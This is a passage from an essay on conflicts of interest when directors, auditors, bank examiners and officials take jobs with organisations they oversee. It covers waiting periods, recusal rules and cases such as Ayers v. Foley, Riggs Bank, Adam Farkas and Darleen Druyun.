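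In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made this kind of challenge harder by amending section 144 of its corporation law. According to the text quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware amends DGCL Section 144 to add safe harbors*, a disinterested director is someone who is not a party to a deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence standards, judges must generally presume that the director is disinterested, unless the director is a party to the deal. To overcome the presumption, a shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Showing only that an interested person nominated or voted for the director is not enough.

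The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, a case about deals with controlling shareholders. WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) reports that the court also allowed the amendments to apply retroactively.

In June, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) became the first judge to apply the new presumption, in *Ayers v. Foley*. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had granted its founder and non-executive chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares, most of which depended on his staying for three more years. He had first asked for $60 million. Two committees of directors who counted as independent under NYSE rules had approved the grant.

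A shareholder who wants to sue on a company's behalf must either ask the board to act first or show that at least half the directors could not consider such a request impartially. Patrick Ayers, the shareholder in this case, had not asked, so he had to make that showing. Will found that the complaint did not overcome the presumption and dismissed the claims over the grant. According to Price Benowitz's *A New Corporate Conflict-of-Interest Law Gets Its First Court Test*, business ties to Foley, past board fees and joint investments in sports teams were not enough to overcome the presumption for three of the five directors whose independence Ayers disputed. Will also applied the presumption beyond the specific approval procedures that the 2025 amendments created, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*.

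Will, however, allowed a claim against the directors over their own pay to proceed, because committee members had a direct interest in the increases they approved for themselves and their colleagues. The directors would have to show that both the process and the amount were fair.

The same distinction would matter if a director negotiated an executive contract while still on the board. As a party to the contract, the director could not rely on the presumption, but the colleagues who approved it could. The director's votes in the months before the talks would be even harder to challenge, because they concerned other matters and the director had no contract with the company at the time.

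### Martina Merz at Thyssenkrupp

Martina Merz became chair of the supervisory board of Thyssenkrupp, a German steel and engineering group, in February 2019. That autumn the board parted with the chief executive, Guido Kerkhoff, who had held the post for little more than a year. It seconded Merz to replace him for at most twelve months from 1 October. In the spring of 2020, about halfway through the secondment, the board gave Merz a regular three-year term as chief executive.

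This was lawful at every step. Germany bans holding both roles but makes an exception for temporary stand-ins, which covered the secondment. Merz had to give up the supervisory seat to stay on as chief executive, but she could do so without a waiting period.

German law would have been stricter about a return to the supervisory board, because it makes former executives wait two years. Parliament added this rule in 2009 out of concern that former executives would protect their own past decisions. Thyssenkrupp's largest shareholder, the Krupp foundation, holds about 21%, too little to waive the wait on its own.

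The prospect of a permanent job creates a separate conflict during a secondment. Thyssenkrupp's supervisory board had to decide who would run the company in the long term while its former chair, Merz, was already doing the job. Its members could watch her at work, so they knew more about her than about any outside candidate, but they also had to assess a colleague who had recently led their meetings. The ban on holding both roles stopped Merz from voting on her own appointment, but it did not undo the working relationships she had built as chair.

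### Dina Powell McCormick at Meta

Dina Powell McCormick, a former Goldman Sachs executive and White House adviser, joined Meta's board in April 2025. She resigned in December, effective immediately, and the securities filing gave no reason, according to VCPost's *Meta's Dina Powell McCormick Resigns From Board After Eight Months* (2025). Board Stewardship's *Dina Powell McCormick Resigns From Meta Board, May Remain Adviser* cited an unnamed source who suggested that she might keep advising the company on investments and strategy. On 12 January 2026, about three weeks after the resignation became public, Meta named her president and vice chairman, as Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman* (2026) reported.

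Meta (2026) presented Dina Powell McCormick's time on the board as a qualification, describing her as "deeply engaged" in its AI plans. *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick* (Austin, 2026) reports that her new responsibilities include jointly leading the division that runs Meta's AI infrastructure.

Nasdaq's rules did not prohibit the move. Because she had already left the board, Meta did not have to reclassify her as non-independent. The three-year look-back would matter only if she left the executive job and wanted to return to the board as an independent member.

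Nothing here shows that she was lenient as a director. An outsider cannot tell from the filing whether she resigned before anyone discussed the executive role with her or because someone had. The timing matters because if talks began in the autumn, she was overseeing people who were considering her for a job. If they began only after she resigned, her conflict as a director was at most a private hope of getting it.

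Meta is a controlled company because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, holds more than half of the votes. Its directors therefore depend on the person they oversee to keep their seats, whether or not they want a job at the company. A waiting period might have delayed Powell McCormick's move, but it would not have made the directors less dependent on Zuckerberg.

### A job the director still hopes for

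Suppose a chief executive tells a director in confidence that a senior post will open in the autumn and that the director would be ideal for it. The company has never employed the director and has paid them only board fees. Neither the exchanges' bright-line tests nor the SEC's audit committee test would disqualify this director, who could stay on the committee that sets the chief executive's pay.

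A director who has signed an employment contract with the company may still pass the bright-line tests until the job starts, because the director is not yet an employee and may not have received any money. The director fails the tests on the first day of work, after the chance to earn the job through lenient oversight has passed.

Boards can act earlier. The NYSE acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every conflict and advises boards to consider all relevant facts when they decide whether a relationship is material. The British list of circumstances is also open-ended. A board could, and probably should, decide that the director is no longer independent, but only if it knows about the talks. Companies usually publish these decisions once a year, before the annual meeting, so a conflict that arises in June and ends in a September appointment can fall between two reviews.

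Independence rules concentrate on past employment for practical reasons. A company secretary can check the dates in an employment record in minutes, but a director's hope of a future job may not be recorded anywhere. Former employees may also feel loyal to old colleagues, and a wait of three or five years allows some of that loyalty to fade. When the job is still to come, the conflict usually grows stronger as the appointment approaches. A rule against it would have to restrict what directors can do after they leave, as the waiting periods for some auditors do.

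Delaware's courts can take a prospective job into account when there is good evidence of it. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court revived a lawsuit against John Haley, who had negotiated the merger of the consultancy Towers Watson with Willis while he was Towers Watson's chief executive. Haley had not told the board about a proposed pay package for running the combined company, which could have been worth about five times his existing pay. The court thought the directors would have wanted to know. Haley was an executive, not an outside director, but the conflict was similar because he was negotiating for one employer while discussing his pay at the next.

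That case involved a specific pay proposal. A director who hopes for a job leaves much less evidence, and since 2025 shareholders have needed more evidence to challenge a director's independence. Exchange rules barely cover future jobs, but when a board finds a director independent under them, a judge must give that finding extra weight. Ayers obtained company documents before suing, including committee records and emails, and still could not overcome the presumption of independence when challenging Foley's grant. The case did not depend on whether anyone hoped for a job, so it remains unclear how much evidence of job talks would be enough.

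### The case for letting directors move

Directors already know the company's finances, strategy and senior staff, and the board has seen how they handle disagreement. Outside candidates may need months to learn the same things, and the board has to judge them from interviews and references. A strict ban on directors moving into management would therefore exclude candidates the board can judge unusually well. It could also make board service less attractive to people in mid-career, who may be the most likely to want an executive job later.

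The argument is strongest in a crisis. If a chief executive dies or is dismissed, a director can take over the next morning while the board starts looking for a successor. Without the exchanges' interim exceptions, a director who filled in for six weeks would lose independent status for three years, and a small board might lose its independent majority.

The urgency of Thyssenkrupp's situation in 2019 made the case a serious one. The company was in financial trouble and planning to dispose of part or all of its lift business. In February 2020, less than five months after Merz took over, it agreed to sell the business for €17.2 billion. Preparations had begun under Kerkhoff, so the sale is weak evidence of what Merz achieved, but an outsider would have had very little time to learn the company before negotiating it.

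A crisis justifies a temporary appointment more clearly than a permanent one. In Hoitash and Mkrtchyan's study, appointments made as quick fixes turned out badly, while planned ones did not. But planning also gives a director more time to hope for the job and avoid upsetting the people who might help them get it, so the appointments that turn out best for the company may involve the longest conflicts of interest.

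A board could keep most of the benefit in an emergency by letting directors fill in but not take the permanent post. Directors would then have less to gain from being lenient beforehand, and the board could search for a successor without an internal favourite. The board would sometimes lose a good candidate, and Thyssenkrupp would have had to change chief executive again within a year under such a rule. The emergency argument is much weaker for most other executive jobs, because a company can usually manage for several months without a new head of policy or a second president. If it can't, it can promote a deputy without taking anyone off its oversight body.

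## Waiting periods for auditors and public officials

Directors can usually join management the day after they leave the board, but many auditors, bank examiners and senior officials have to wait before working for a company they have checked. Unlike independence tests, these rules apply to a job the person has not yet taken. They differ in whom they bind, which can matter as much as the length of the wait.

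### Auditors who join a client

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. An auditor can still take one of these jobs without being fined. But a listed company needs an independent audit, so it may have to choose between hiring the auditor and keeping its audit firm.

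The SEC's detailed rules (2003) bind the partner who leads the audit, the partner who reviews that work and anyone else who spent more than ten hours on it. They cover moves into any job with influence over financial reporting, which is a wider set of jobs than the Act lists, according to FindLaw's *Recent Rulemaking Activity by the Securities and Exchange Commission*. In an emergency, the company's audit committee can allow an exception if it decides that the appointment serves investors.

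The one-year wait can last much longer than a year because it is counted back from the start of an audit. Under the SEC's rules, each audit begins the day after the company files its annual report for the previous year. Suppose a company's financial year is the calendar year and a partner leaves its audit team on 30 June 2025. If the company files its 2025 report on 2 March 2026, the 2026 audit begins on 3 March, and the partner was on the team for part of the year before that date. If she becomes finance chief on 1 September 2026, fourteen months after leaving the team, her old firm cannot audit the 2026 accounts. If she waits until 1 April 2027, the relevant audit is the one that began in March 2027, and she did no work for the client in the year before it. By then the firm has completed a full annual audit without her, and it can keep the client.

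Since a 2014 amendment, the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) has required member states to prohibit the partner in charge of an audit from taking a key management post at the client for at least one year. The wait is two years if the client is a public-interest entity, which usually means a listed company, a bank or an insurer. The same restriction covers seats on the client's audit committee and non-executive and supervisory board seats. Other qualified auditors who worked directly on the audit must wait a year. The waiting period starts when the person stops working on that client's audit, and national law sets the penalty.

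A Finnish case concerned when an auditor "takes up" a post. On 12 July 2018 an auditor signed a contract to become finance director of a company whose accounts he had audited until that day. He started in February 2019, after another audit firm had taken over and completed the audit of the 2018 accounts. The Finnish authority fined him €50,000. He admitted breaking the two-year rule but wanted a smaller fine, arguing that the breach began only on his first day at work. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that he had taken up the post when he signed. The Court reasoned that investors must be able to trust an audit, and that a contract with the client, or even talks about one, could make them doubt work the auditor had already finished.

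Section 206 would probably not have affected this auditor, because his old firm no longer audited the company. The American rule does more to protect the next audit, on which former colleagues might defer to him, than the last one, on which he might have been lenient while hoping for the job. The European reading also makes it harder for a company to weaken the deterrent by promising in a contract to hold the post open.

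### Bank examiners and the Riggs affair

Riggs Bank in Washington held millions of dollars for Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, and hid his accounts from federal examiners for two years. Ashley Lee of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, was the lead examiner for Riggs from 1998 to 2002. *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that Lee had advised against formal action in 2001, although three examinations had exposed weak controls against money laundering. According to two of his examiners, he ordered in July 2002 that their memorandum on the Pinochet accounts be kept out of the agency's electronic files. Lee denied this.

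Riggs offered Lee a senior post after learning that he was about to retire. Lee recused himself from the bank's affairs on 8 August, retired on 3 October and joined the bank. According to American Banker's *In Brief*, Riggs put him on paid leave in 2004 while the Justice Department investigated whether he had improperly influenced examination reports.

The Senate report does not show that Lee had a job at Riggs in mind when he gave his advice in 2001 or handled the Pinochet papers, although the order of events looks bad. His superiors accepted that advice and took no formal action in 2002, even after learning about the accounts. Lead examiners often worked inside the banks they supervised and came to know the executives well. If that closeness explains Lee's conduct, a waiting period would have made little difference.

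Lee was already subject to contact bans under 18 U.S.C. 207, a section of the US criminal code. It permanently bars former federal employees from representing anyone before the government on a particular matter in which they took part personally and substantially. For matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year in government, the bar lasts two years. The same section contains the one-year contact ban for well-paid officials, which some avoid by keeping their salaries down. Breaches can lead to fines and up to a year in prison, or five years if they are wilful. None of these bans stops former officials from taking a job or advising colleagues behind the scenes.

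Lee did not get the required OCC approval before attending meetings in 2004 where agency staff discussed Riggs's money-laundering controls. He told Senate investigators that he had deliberately stayed silent to comply with the ban. Under OCC guidance, current examiners were also supposed to keep a former lead examiner out of such meetings, but none did.

Later that year Congress barred senior examiners from taking the job itself. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) prohibits them from working for pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant of a bank they examined, or of a company that controls it, for one year after leaving their agency. The rule applies to examiners who had lead responsibility for the bank for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. In the regulators' example, an examiner led a bank's supervision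 from May to October 2005 and left the agency on 1 January 2006. The bank could not hire that person until 2 January 2007.

An examiner who stops examining a bank and then spends a full year on other work at the agency can join the bank immediately after resigning, in effect serving the waiting period on full salary. The rule also has a gap, because an examiner can immediately join another subsidiary of the bank's parent company.

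The head of the agency can waive the bar if the waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision. Otherwise, if an examiner breaks the rule, the agency must seek an industry ban of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000 (the 2005 figure), or both. The credit union regulator adopted its own version, according to CU Times' *Riggs Bank Rule Effective Dec. 17* (2005). The Federal Reserve extended the bar to more of its senior examiners in 2016, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016).

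### Ministers, officials and commissioners

In Britain, former ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before taking any outside job within two years of leaving government. Until October 2025 they applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* explains that ACOBA's advice had no legal force and that the committee could only report breaches to ministers. Markson (2025) reports in *Revolving-doors shakeup* that its former chair Eric Pickles told MPs it was "dead in the water".

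The government closed ACOBA and divided its work. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister who announced the change, said that former ministers would now apply to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. The most senior officials apply to the Civil Service Commission, which also oversees recruitment. Departments still handle the vast majority of officials' applications, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), but the Commission will now audit their decisions.

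The reform left the rules largely unchanged. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* require the officials who run departments to wait at least three months after their last day of paid service before taking a new job. Its *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* set the same minimum for former Cabinet members. The adviser can waive this minimum for a minister, and the Commission can recommend a waiver for an official. Either can propose a wait of up to two years or call a job unsuitable. The prime minister makes the final decision for the most senior officials. Both groups normally face a two-year ban on lobbying the government.

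The prime minister may now ask a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay their severance pay of three months' salary. But the Institute for Government notes that nobody can force them to repay it without new legislation. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned on leaving that the reforms needed to go further.

For two years after leaving office, former members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, must notify it of new work under its 2018 code of conduct. If the work relates to their old portfolio, the Commission consults an independent ethics committee before deciding whether the work is acceptable. They may not lobby the Commission on matters from that portfolio during those two years. Former presidents must follow both rules for three years. The EU treaties let the Court of Justice take away a former commissioner's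 pension for failing to act with integrity and discretion in accepting a new post. Only the Commission or the member states' governments, acting through the Council, can bring such a case.

### Adam Farkas and the European Banking Authority

EU staff who want to take a new job within two years of leaving must tell their institution. The institution can forbid the move or attach conditions if the job relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with the institution's interests. In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps regulate Europe's banks and runs stress tests on them, had to apply these rules to its executive director, Adam Farkas.

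A recruitment firm contacted Adam Farkas of the European Banking Authority (EBA) on 18 April 2019 on behalf of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME). Agence Europe's *EBA should have prohibited transfer of Adam Farkas to AFME, says Ombudsman* describes AFME as one of the financial sector's main lobbies. AFME interviewed him for the job of chief executive between May and July. He kept all his duties at the EBA throughout those months, including work on new international standards for banks. He also attended an AFME event and agreed to circulate its position papers inside the EBA. AFME offered him the job on 29 July, and he told the EBA's chair on 1 August.

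The EBA considered forbidding Farkas's move to AFME but concluded that, given his right to work, it could manage the conflict with restrictions. He gave up policy work in late August and spent his last three months at the EBA on paid leave. He started at AFME on 1 February 2020 and could not contact EBA staff professionally for two years from that date. For eighteen months after leaving the EBA, he also could not help AFME on subjects he had handled in his last three years at the EBA.

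Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, found two instances of maladministration. First, the EBA had allowed the move. She wrote that if this case did not justify a prohibition, no case would. Second, the EBA had left Farkas with access to confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks after he told its chair about the move.

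O'Reilly argued that the EBA could not monitor its own restrictions. Farkas could not forget what he knew, and he could advise AFME's staff on how to lobby the EBA even if he never contacted it himself. She did not find that he had favoured AFME while in office. The EBA maintained that his work during the interviews had created no risk of a conflict.

By then the EBA could no longer withdraw its permission, because Farkas had already acted on it, but it accepted the European Ombudsman's recommendations for future cases. It also refused to let him become a non-executive director of a lobby group for the British financial industry, according to her *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*. The EBA's job advertisements now summarise the restrictions that apply after staff leave.

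### Three aims of a waiting period

The British rules for officials aim to prevent three problems. Hope of a job might influence officials while they are in office, they might exploit their contacts after leaving, and their new employer might gain from confidential information. A single waiting period may deal well with one of these problems and badly with another.

A rule weakens the incentive only if people know about it when they take up the oversight role and expect it to apply to them. The EBA chose its restrictions for Farkas after AFME had made its offer, so they could not have influenced his conduct during the interviews. A bar on the job itself is the most direct remedy, particularly if it also prevents the person from signing a contract during the wait. A contact ban makes the job less valuable only if the employer wants the person for their contacts.

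Inside knowledge starts to go out of date when a person loses access to new information, which may be well before they leave. Farkas had lost access four months before he joined AFME. The length of the wait can also depend on a particular secret. In one case the UK government told a departing Treasury official not to work with financial services clients for three months or until it had published its strategy for the sector, whichever was shorter.

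An overseer who joins the management they used to oversee mainly brings knowledge of their former colleagues. That knowledge loses its value as those colleagues leave the oversight body and old disputes end, so a fixed number of months is only a rough guide to how long the waiting period should be.

If the aim is to limit a person's influence over former colleagues, the right rule is a contact ban, which can let the person start work at once. The ban works best if it also binds those colleagues, since they can refuse a meeting. The European Parliament took this approach with Farkas, suggesting that its members and EU officials avoid contact with him in his new role for two years. But a contact ban would be awkward for an executive whose job includes briefing the body they have just left. The organisation would have to give those briefings to someone else or delay the appointment.

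### Whom the rule binds

| Rule | Who is bound | When the clock starts | Who can relax it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 206 | The old audit firm | The year is counted back from the start of an audit | The company's audit committee, in an emergency | The firm may not audit the company |
| EU audit directive | The auditor | At the end of work on the client's audit | Article 22a provides no waiver | Depends on national law |
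| US bank examiner rule | The examiner | On leaving the agency | The head of the agency | Industry ban, fine or both |
| 18 U.S.C. 207 | The former official | On leaving government, but one ban is permanent | The statute has narrow exceptions | Fine or prison |
| EU staff rules | The former staff member | On leaving the service | The institution decides case by case | Disciplinary action, which can reduce a pension |
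| European Commission code | The former commissioner | On leaving office | The Commission decides case by case | Possible loss of pension |
| UK appointment rules | The former minister or official | On leaving office | The adviser, the Commission, the department or the prime minister, depending on rank | For ministers, a request to repay severance pay |

Most of these rules bind the person who moves. That is fair in one sense, because the person chooses whether to take the job, but someone who has already left can be hard to punish. A regulator needs to control something the person still values, such as a pension or a future in the industry. A five-year ban from banking, for example, may deter a bank examiner more than a fine.

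Section 206 binds an organisation rather than an individual. The SEC can easily see who audits a company and who its finance chief is, and it does not have to prove intent. But a company determined to hire its auditor can still do so by changing audit firms.

A private oversight body cannot ban anyone from an industry or send them to prison. It could require members to agree by contract not to take a management job for a set time, but it would then have to enforce that agreement against a former colleague. A rule that forbids the company to hire them would instead bind an organisation the body still oversees, and an executive appointment that broke the rule would be hard to hide.

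### Objections and replies

An organisation with a waiting period can lose good recruits, both to management and, as the study of American state legislatures suggests, to the oversight body. A narrow bar reduces this loss. The bank examiner rule leaves an examiner free to join any unrelated bank. The campaigners who complained about Farkas similarly argued that refusing him the AFME job would have barred him from one problematic post and left him free to work elsewhere.

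Hardship is a more serious objection for full-time officials, whose salary stops when they leave. Paid leave is one way to reduce it. British departments should first try to find other work for an official who has to wait, and can consider paying compensation if there is none. Former commissioners can draw a transitional allowance for up to two years. A part-time trustee with another career would usually need less help, but might still lose a lot of money by turning down an executive salary.

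If the future employer pays the person during the waiting period, the person is already receiving money from the management they oversaw, and the employer has good reason to keep the job open. Both effects restore part of the incentive that the wait is meant to remove. The oversight body could instead pay the person's old salary, provided that management doesn't control the body's budget.

The length of any wait is partly arbitrary. José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2016, twenty months after leaving office. The notification period at the time was eighteen months. Little had probably changed since the seventeenth month, when he would still have had to notify the Commission. The Commission later extended the period to three years for former presidents. A fixed period still lets people know in advance what they can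 do, and the oversight body doesn't have to argue about each candidate. Linking the wait to an event, as section 206 does with the annual audit, gives a better reason for its length but makes the end date harder to predict.

A waiting period will barely affect overseers' behaviour in office if they expect a waiver. But a rule with no exceptions would sometimes block a harmless move or leave an urgent post empty. The test for bank examiners is a sensible compromise, because it depends on whether a waiver would damage supervision, not on how much the bank wants the person. Someone who does not work with the applicant or the new employer should make the decision, though this is difficult to arrange in a small body. Publishing the reasons before the job starts would give outsiders a chance to object, but in Britain the adviser and the Commission usually publish their advice only after the person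 has announced or started the job.

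## Disclosure and recusal once job talks begin

Waiting periods start when an overseer leaves, but the conflict is usually strongest in the weeks before, when the overseer is discussing a job and still has a vote. US federal ethics law has unusually detailed rules for those weeks, which take effect well before anyone makes an offer.

### When a federal official is "seeking employment"

Under 18 U.S.C. 208, officials commit a crime if they play a substantial personal part in a matter that affects the finances of someone with whom they are negotiating or have arranged a job. The matter might be a contract, an application or an investigation. Giving advice counts as taking part, according to the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). A wilful breach can lead to five years in prison.

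The ethics regulations also cover officials who have not yet begun to negotiate but are "seeking employment". According to eCFR's *§ 2635.603 Definitions*, officials start seeking employment when they approach an employer about a job, or when they answer an employer's approach with anything but a rejection. Contact through a recruiter counts once the recruiter has named the employer. An unpaid board seat counts as a job.

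In one of the regulation's examples, a government auditor is checking a contractor's accounts when the contractor's head of accounting asks whether the auditor might be interested in leaving. The auditor begins seeking employment by asking what kind of work would be involved. If the two later meet to discuss the duties and the auditor's qualifications, they are negotiating, even if neither mentions salary.

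From the auditor's first question, the official must stop working on matters that directly and predictably affect the employer's finances. This duty normally ends when either side says no and the talks stop, or two months after the official sent a CV that drew no interest. Postponing the talks does not end the duty. Before negotiations start, the agency can authorise the official in writing to keep working on a matter. Once they start, the official needs a formal waiver under section 208, for which whoever appointed them must usually decide in advance that the interest is too small to affect their work.

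The STOCK Act of 2012 also required senior officials who file public financial disclosure reports to give written notice of job negotiations. *Title 5* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to give an ethics official a signed statement with the employer's name and the date the talks began, within three business days of starting to negotiate. They must also file a notice of recusal if there is a conflict or the appearance of one. The ethics official does not have to tell their supervisor.

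A senior official who asks what a job would involve has to recuse at once but owes no STOCK Act notice until negotiations begin. A small oversight body would do better to require disclosure as soon as a member has to recuse, because the other members cannot keep papers from her, or stop asking for her opinion, if they don't know about the possible job.

### Auditors and judges

Audit staff must similarly tell their firm about any conversation with a client about a possible job, under a standard from the Independence Standards Board, a former American rule-maker. Journal of Accountancy explains that the firm must then take them off the audit immediately and check whether they were sceptical enough in their earlier work. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, still includes the standard among its independence rules.

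The test for judges depends more on appearances. In 1985 Thomas McMillen, a federal judge in Chicago, was thinking of returning to private practice and asked a recruiter to approach law firms without naming him. He was about to try an antitrust case that the tyre company Dunlop had brought against PepsiCo and Wilson Sporting Goods. The recruiter called the firms on both sides. McMillen remembered telling him not to contact them, but the recruiter did not remember this. The defendants' firm said it was not interested, and a partner at the plaintiff's firm never returned the call. McMillen then decided to rejoin his old firm. The defendants asked him to withdraw from the case, and he refused.

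In *Pepsico, Inc., and Wilson Sporting Goods Co. v. Mcmillen* (Posner, 1985), the appeals court ordered Judge McMillen to recuse himself, although it found no actual impropriety and saw no realistic prospect that he would ever work for either law firm in the case. The test was whether a disinterested observer who knew all the facts would seriously doubt that justice would be done. Such an observer might wonder whether McMillen would unconsciously favour the firm that had not clearly turned him down. The court gave more weight to the principle that a judge should not explore jobs with any lawyer in a case he is about to try, even indirectly and by accident.

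Posner called the holding narrow, and it does not bind private trustees. But it avoids having to prove what someone was thinking, which would be just as hard with a trustee. It also caused little disruption for the court, since another judge could take the case.

### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

Darleen Druyun was the US Air Force's top career procurement official. In 2002 she oversaw negotiations to lease 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing for about $20 billion. Two years earlier, Boeing had hired her daughter and future son-in-law at her request.

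Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, pleaded guilty to helping Druyun break section 208. The statement of facts he accepted, published with his plea (Department of Justice, 2004), dates almost every step of the talks. On 13 August 2002, Druyun told Sears that she was thinking of retiring that year. He said he would like to discuss a job at the appropriate time, and she replied that she had to finish some Boeing work first. Under the current regulation, that reply would count as seeking employment, because she had postponed the talks without refusing them.

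She was also talking to Lockheed Martin, Boeing's main competitor, and on 26 August she formally recused herself from Lockheed's affairs but not from Boeing's. In September her daughter emailed Sears to explain that her mother could not talk to him because of the tanker lease, and described the kind of post her mother wanted. Boeing's senior executives discussed hiring her on 7 and 8 October. They valued her experience and did not want Lockheed to hire her.

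On 16 October Druyun verbally accepted a job at Lockheed. The next day she met Sears in a private room at Orlando airport and told him that she had not recused herself from Boeing matters and that they should not be discussing a job. They then discussed the post, the usual salary, a signing bonus and possible start dates. Sears reported the "non-meeting" to other executives and recommended offering her $250,000 a year. On 22 October she attended a Pentagon meeting about the terms of the tanker lease and a fair price for the aircraft.

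Druyun finally recused herself from Boeing matters on 5 November, the day of her second meeting with Sears. She retired ten days later and started at Boeing in January 2003. When the company's lawyers looked into her hiring that summer, she and Sears agreed to say they had first discussed a job on 5 November. Emails and an entry in his calendar contradicted them. Boeing dismissed Sears that November and fired Druyun after about ten months in the job, as HeraldNet's *Tanker figure sentenced* (2004) reported.

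Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April 2004 but denied favouring Boeing. According to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004), she changed her account after failing a polygraph in July, and admitted altering a notebook to support her earlier version. She now said she had agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate, as a "parting gift". She had also given Boeing another manufacturer's pricing data, according to Jablonski's *Former Air Force official gets nine months in prison*. Sears got four months, as JURIST's *Former Boeing CFO sentenced* (2005) reported. The tanker deal collapsed. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million in a settlement that also covered claims over rocket launches, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006).

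Druyun pleaded guilty before she admitted any favouritism. Prosecutors had to show only that she had negotiated a job while working on Boeing's business, and the emails gave the exact dates. An oversight body's rule could likewise make a breach depend on dates, not on whether a vote was too lenient.

Recusal in August would have kept her out of the last months of the tanker negotiations, but some of the harm came earlier. Boeing won a contract to modernise the electronics of C-130 transport aircraft in 2001, more than a year before she discussed a job for herself. She later said that an objective official might not have chosen Boeing, and that gratitude for her relatives' jobs had influenced her decisions. A disclosure rule should therefore cover jobs for close relatives as well as the overseer's own job talks.

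### Hints, refusals and private hopes

Suppose a chief executive tells a trustee over lunch that the company could use someone like her. Under the federal definition, neither the remark nor her silence in response means she is seeking employment. She has rejected the approach if she thanks him, says she is happy where she is and adds that she will remember his interest. But she is seeking employment if she says she would like to talk after the current review.

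The distinction is clear enough to apply, but either reply could leave her hoping for the job. The Department of Commerce's *Seeking Employment* (2018) tells staff that a rejection must not leave open the possibility of a job, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to remember someone's interest. An oversight body could ask members to report every approach from management, however they replied. Reporting would be a small burden on the trustee, and her colleagues would learn that management was recruiting among them.

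A trustee who declines an offer normally no longer needs to recuse herself, but the talks may still influence her. She may feel flattered or hope for a better offer. If the company ended the talks, she may resent it. The federal rules let an agency extend a recusal after failed talks if a reasonable person might still question the official's impartiality. The other trustees could make the same judgement if they knew about the offer.

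No disclosure rule can address a member's hope for a management job if she never mentions it. The body could ask every member once a year whether they would consider such a job, but it would find a "perhaps" hard to act on and would have no way to disprove a false "no."

Management might also open job talks to sideline a critic. If every approach forced a trustee to recuse, a chief executive could keep an opponent from voting just by raising the possibility of a job. The federal rule largely prevents this, because an official who promptly refuses can stay on the matter. But a critic who spends even a week considering the job must recuse herself for that week, and management can time the approach to coincide with a vote. The body could require executives to get the chair's agreement before approaching a member, and postpone contested votes until the talks end. Neither measure helps if the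 critic takes the job, because she then leaves the body.

### When the conflict covers the whole relationship

Recusal works best when someone handles many separate matters and only a few involve the prospective employer. A government auditor can hand one contractor's accounts to a colleague and carry on with the others. But a trustee who oversees a single company elects its directors, questions its plans and advises its executives, and all of this work affects the people who might hire her. A thorough recusal would leave her with almost nothing to do.

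Under the federal rules, an agency can put an official on leave during a job search, or take other appropriate action, if recusal would keep the official from matters central to their current job.

The federal test also covers only matters that affect the employer's finances, which would be too narrow for a mission oversight body. Executives may badly want the trustees to accept a weaker safety policy or keep a friendly director, even if nobody can predict the effect on profits. A trustee in job talks should withdraw from anything management cares about, which in practice is nearly everything on the agenda.

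Even after a member recuses herself, some of her influence is hard to remove, because colleagues may ask for her view informally or guess it from what she said earlier. The regulation's examples suggest that officials tell their co-workers about a recusal so that nobody consults them on the matter.

### The arithmetic of a five-member body

Suppose a body has five seats and a quorum of three, and one member has recused herself. Each remaining member is equally likely to vote for or against a motion, independently of the others. The result depends on whether the motion needs a majority of the votes cast or three votes, a majority of all five seats.

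| Situation | Members voting | Chance of a tie | Chance of passing by a majority of votes cast | Chance of passing if three votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five vote | 5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| One recusal | 4 | 37.5% | 31% | 31% |
| One recusal, one vacancy | 3 | 0% | 50% | 12.5% |
| One recusal, two vacancies | 2 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

In the last case, the two remaining members cannot hold a valid meeting unless the rules count the recused member towards the quorum or base the quorum on filled seats. With one vacancy there are no ties, but any one member can block the motion if it needs three votes.

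Even with strong support, a motion that needs a fixed number of votes can become much less likely to pass when fewer members vote. If each member has an 80% chance of voting to replace a poor director and the motion needs three votes, it passes 94% of the time with five voters, 82% with four and 51% with three. These figures are only a guide because they treat votes as independent, whereas real trustees discuss matters and influence each other.

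If a recusal leaves the trustees deadlocked, the motion fails and nothing changes. That usually suits management when the trustees want to replace a director, but it blocks management when management needs their consent. Recusal therefore does more damage to a body whose main power is to appoint and remove people than to one that mainly approves or vetoes plans.

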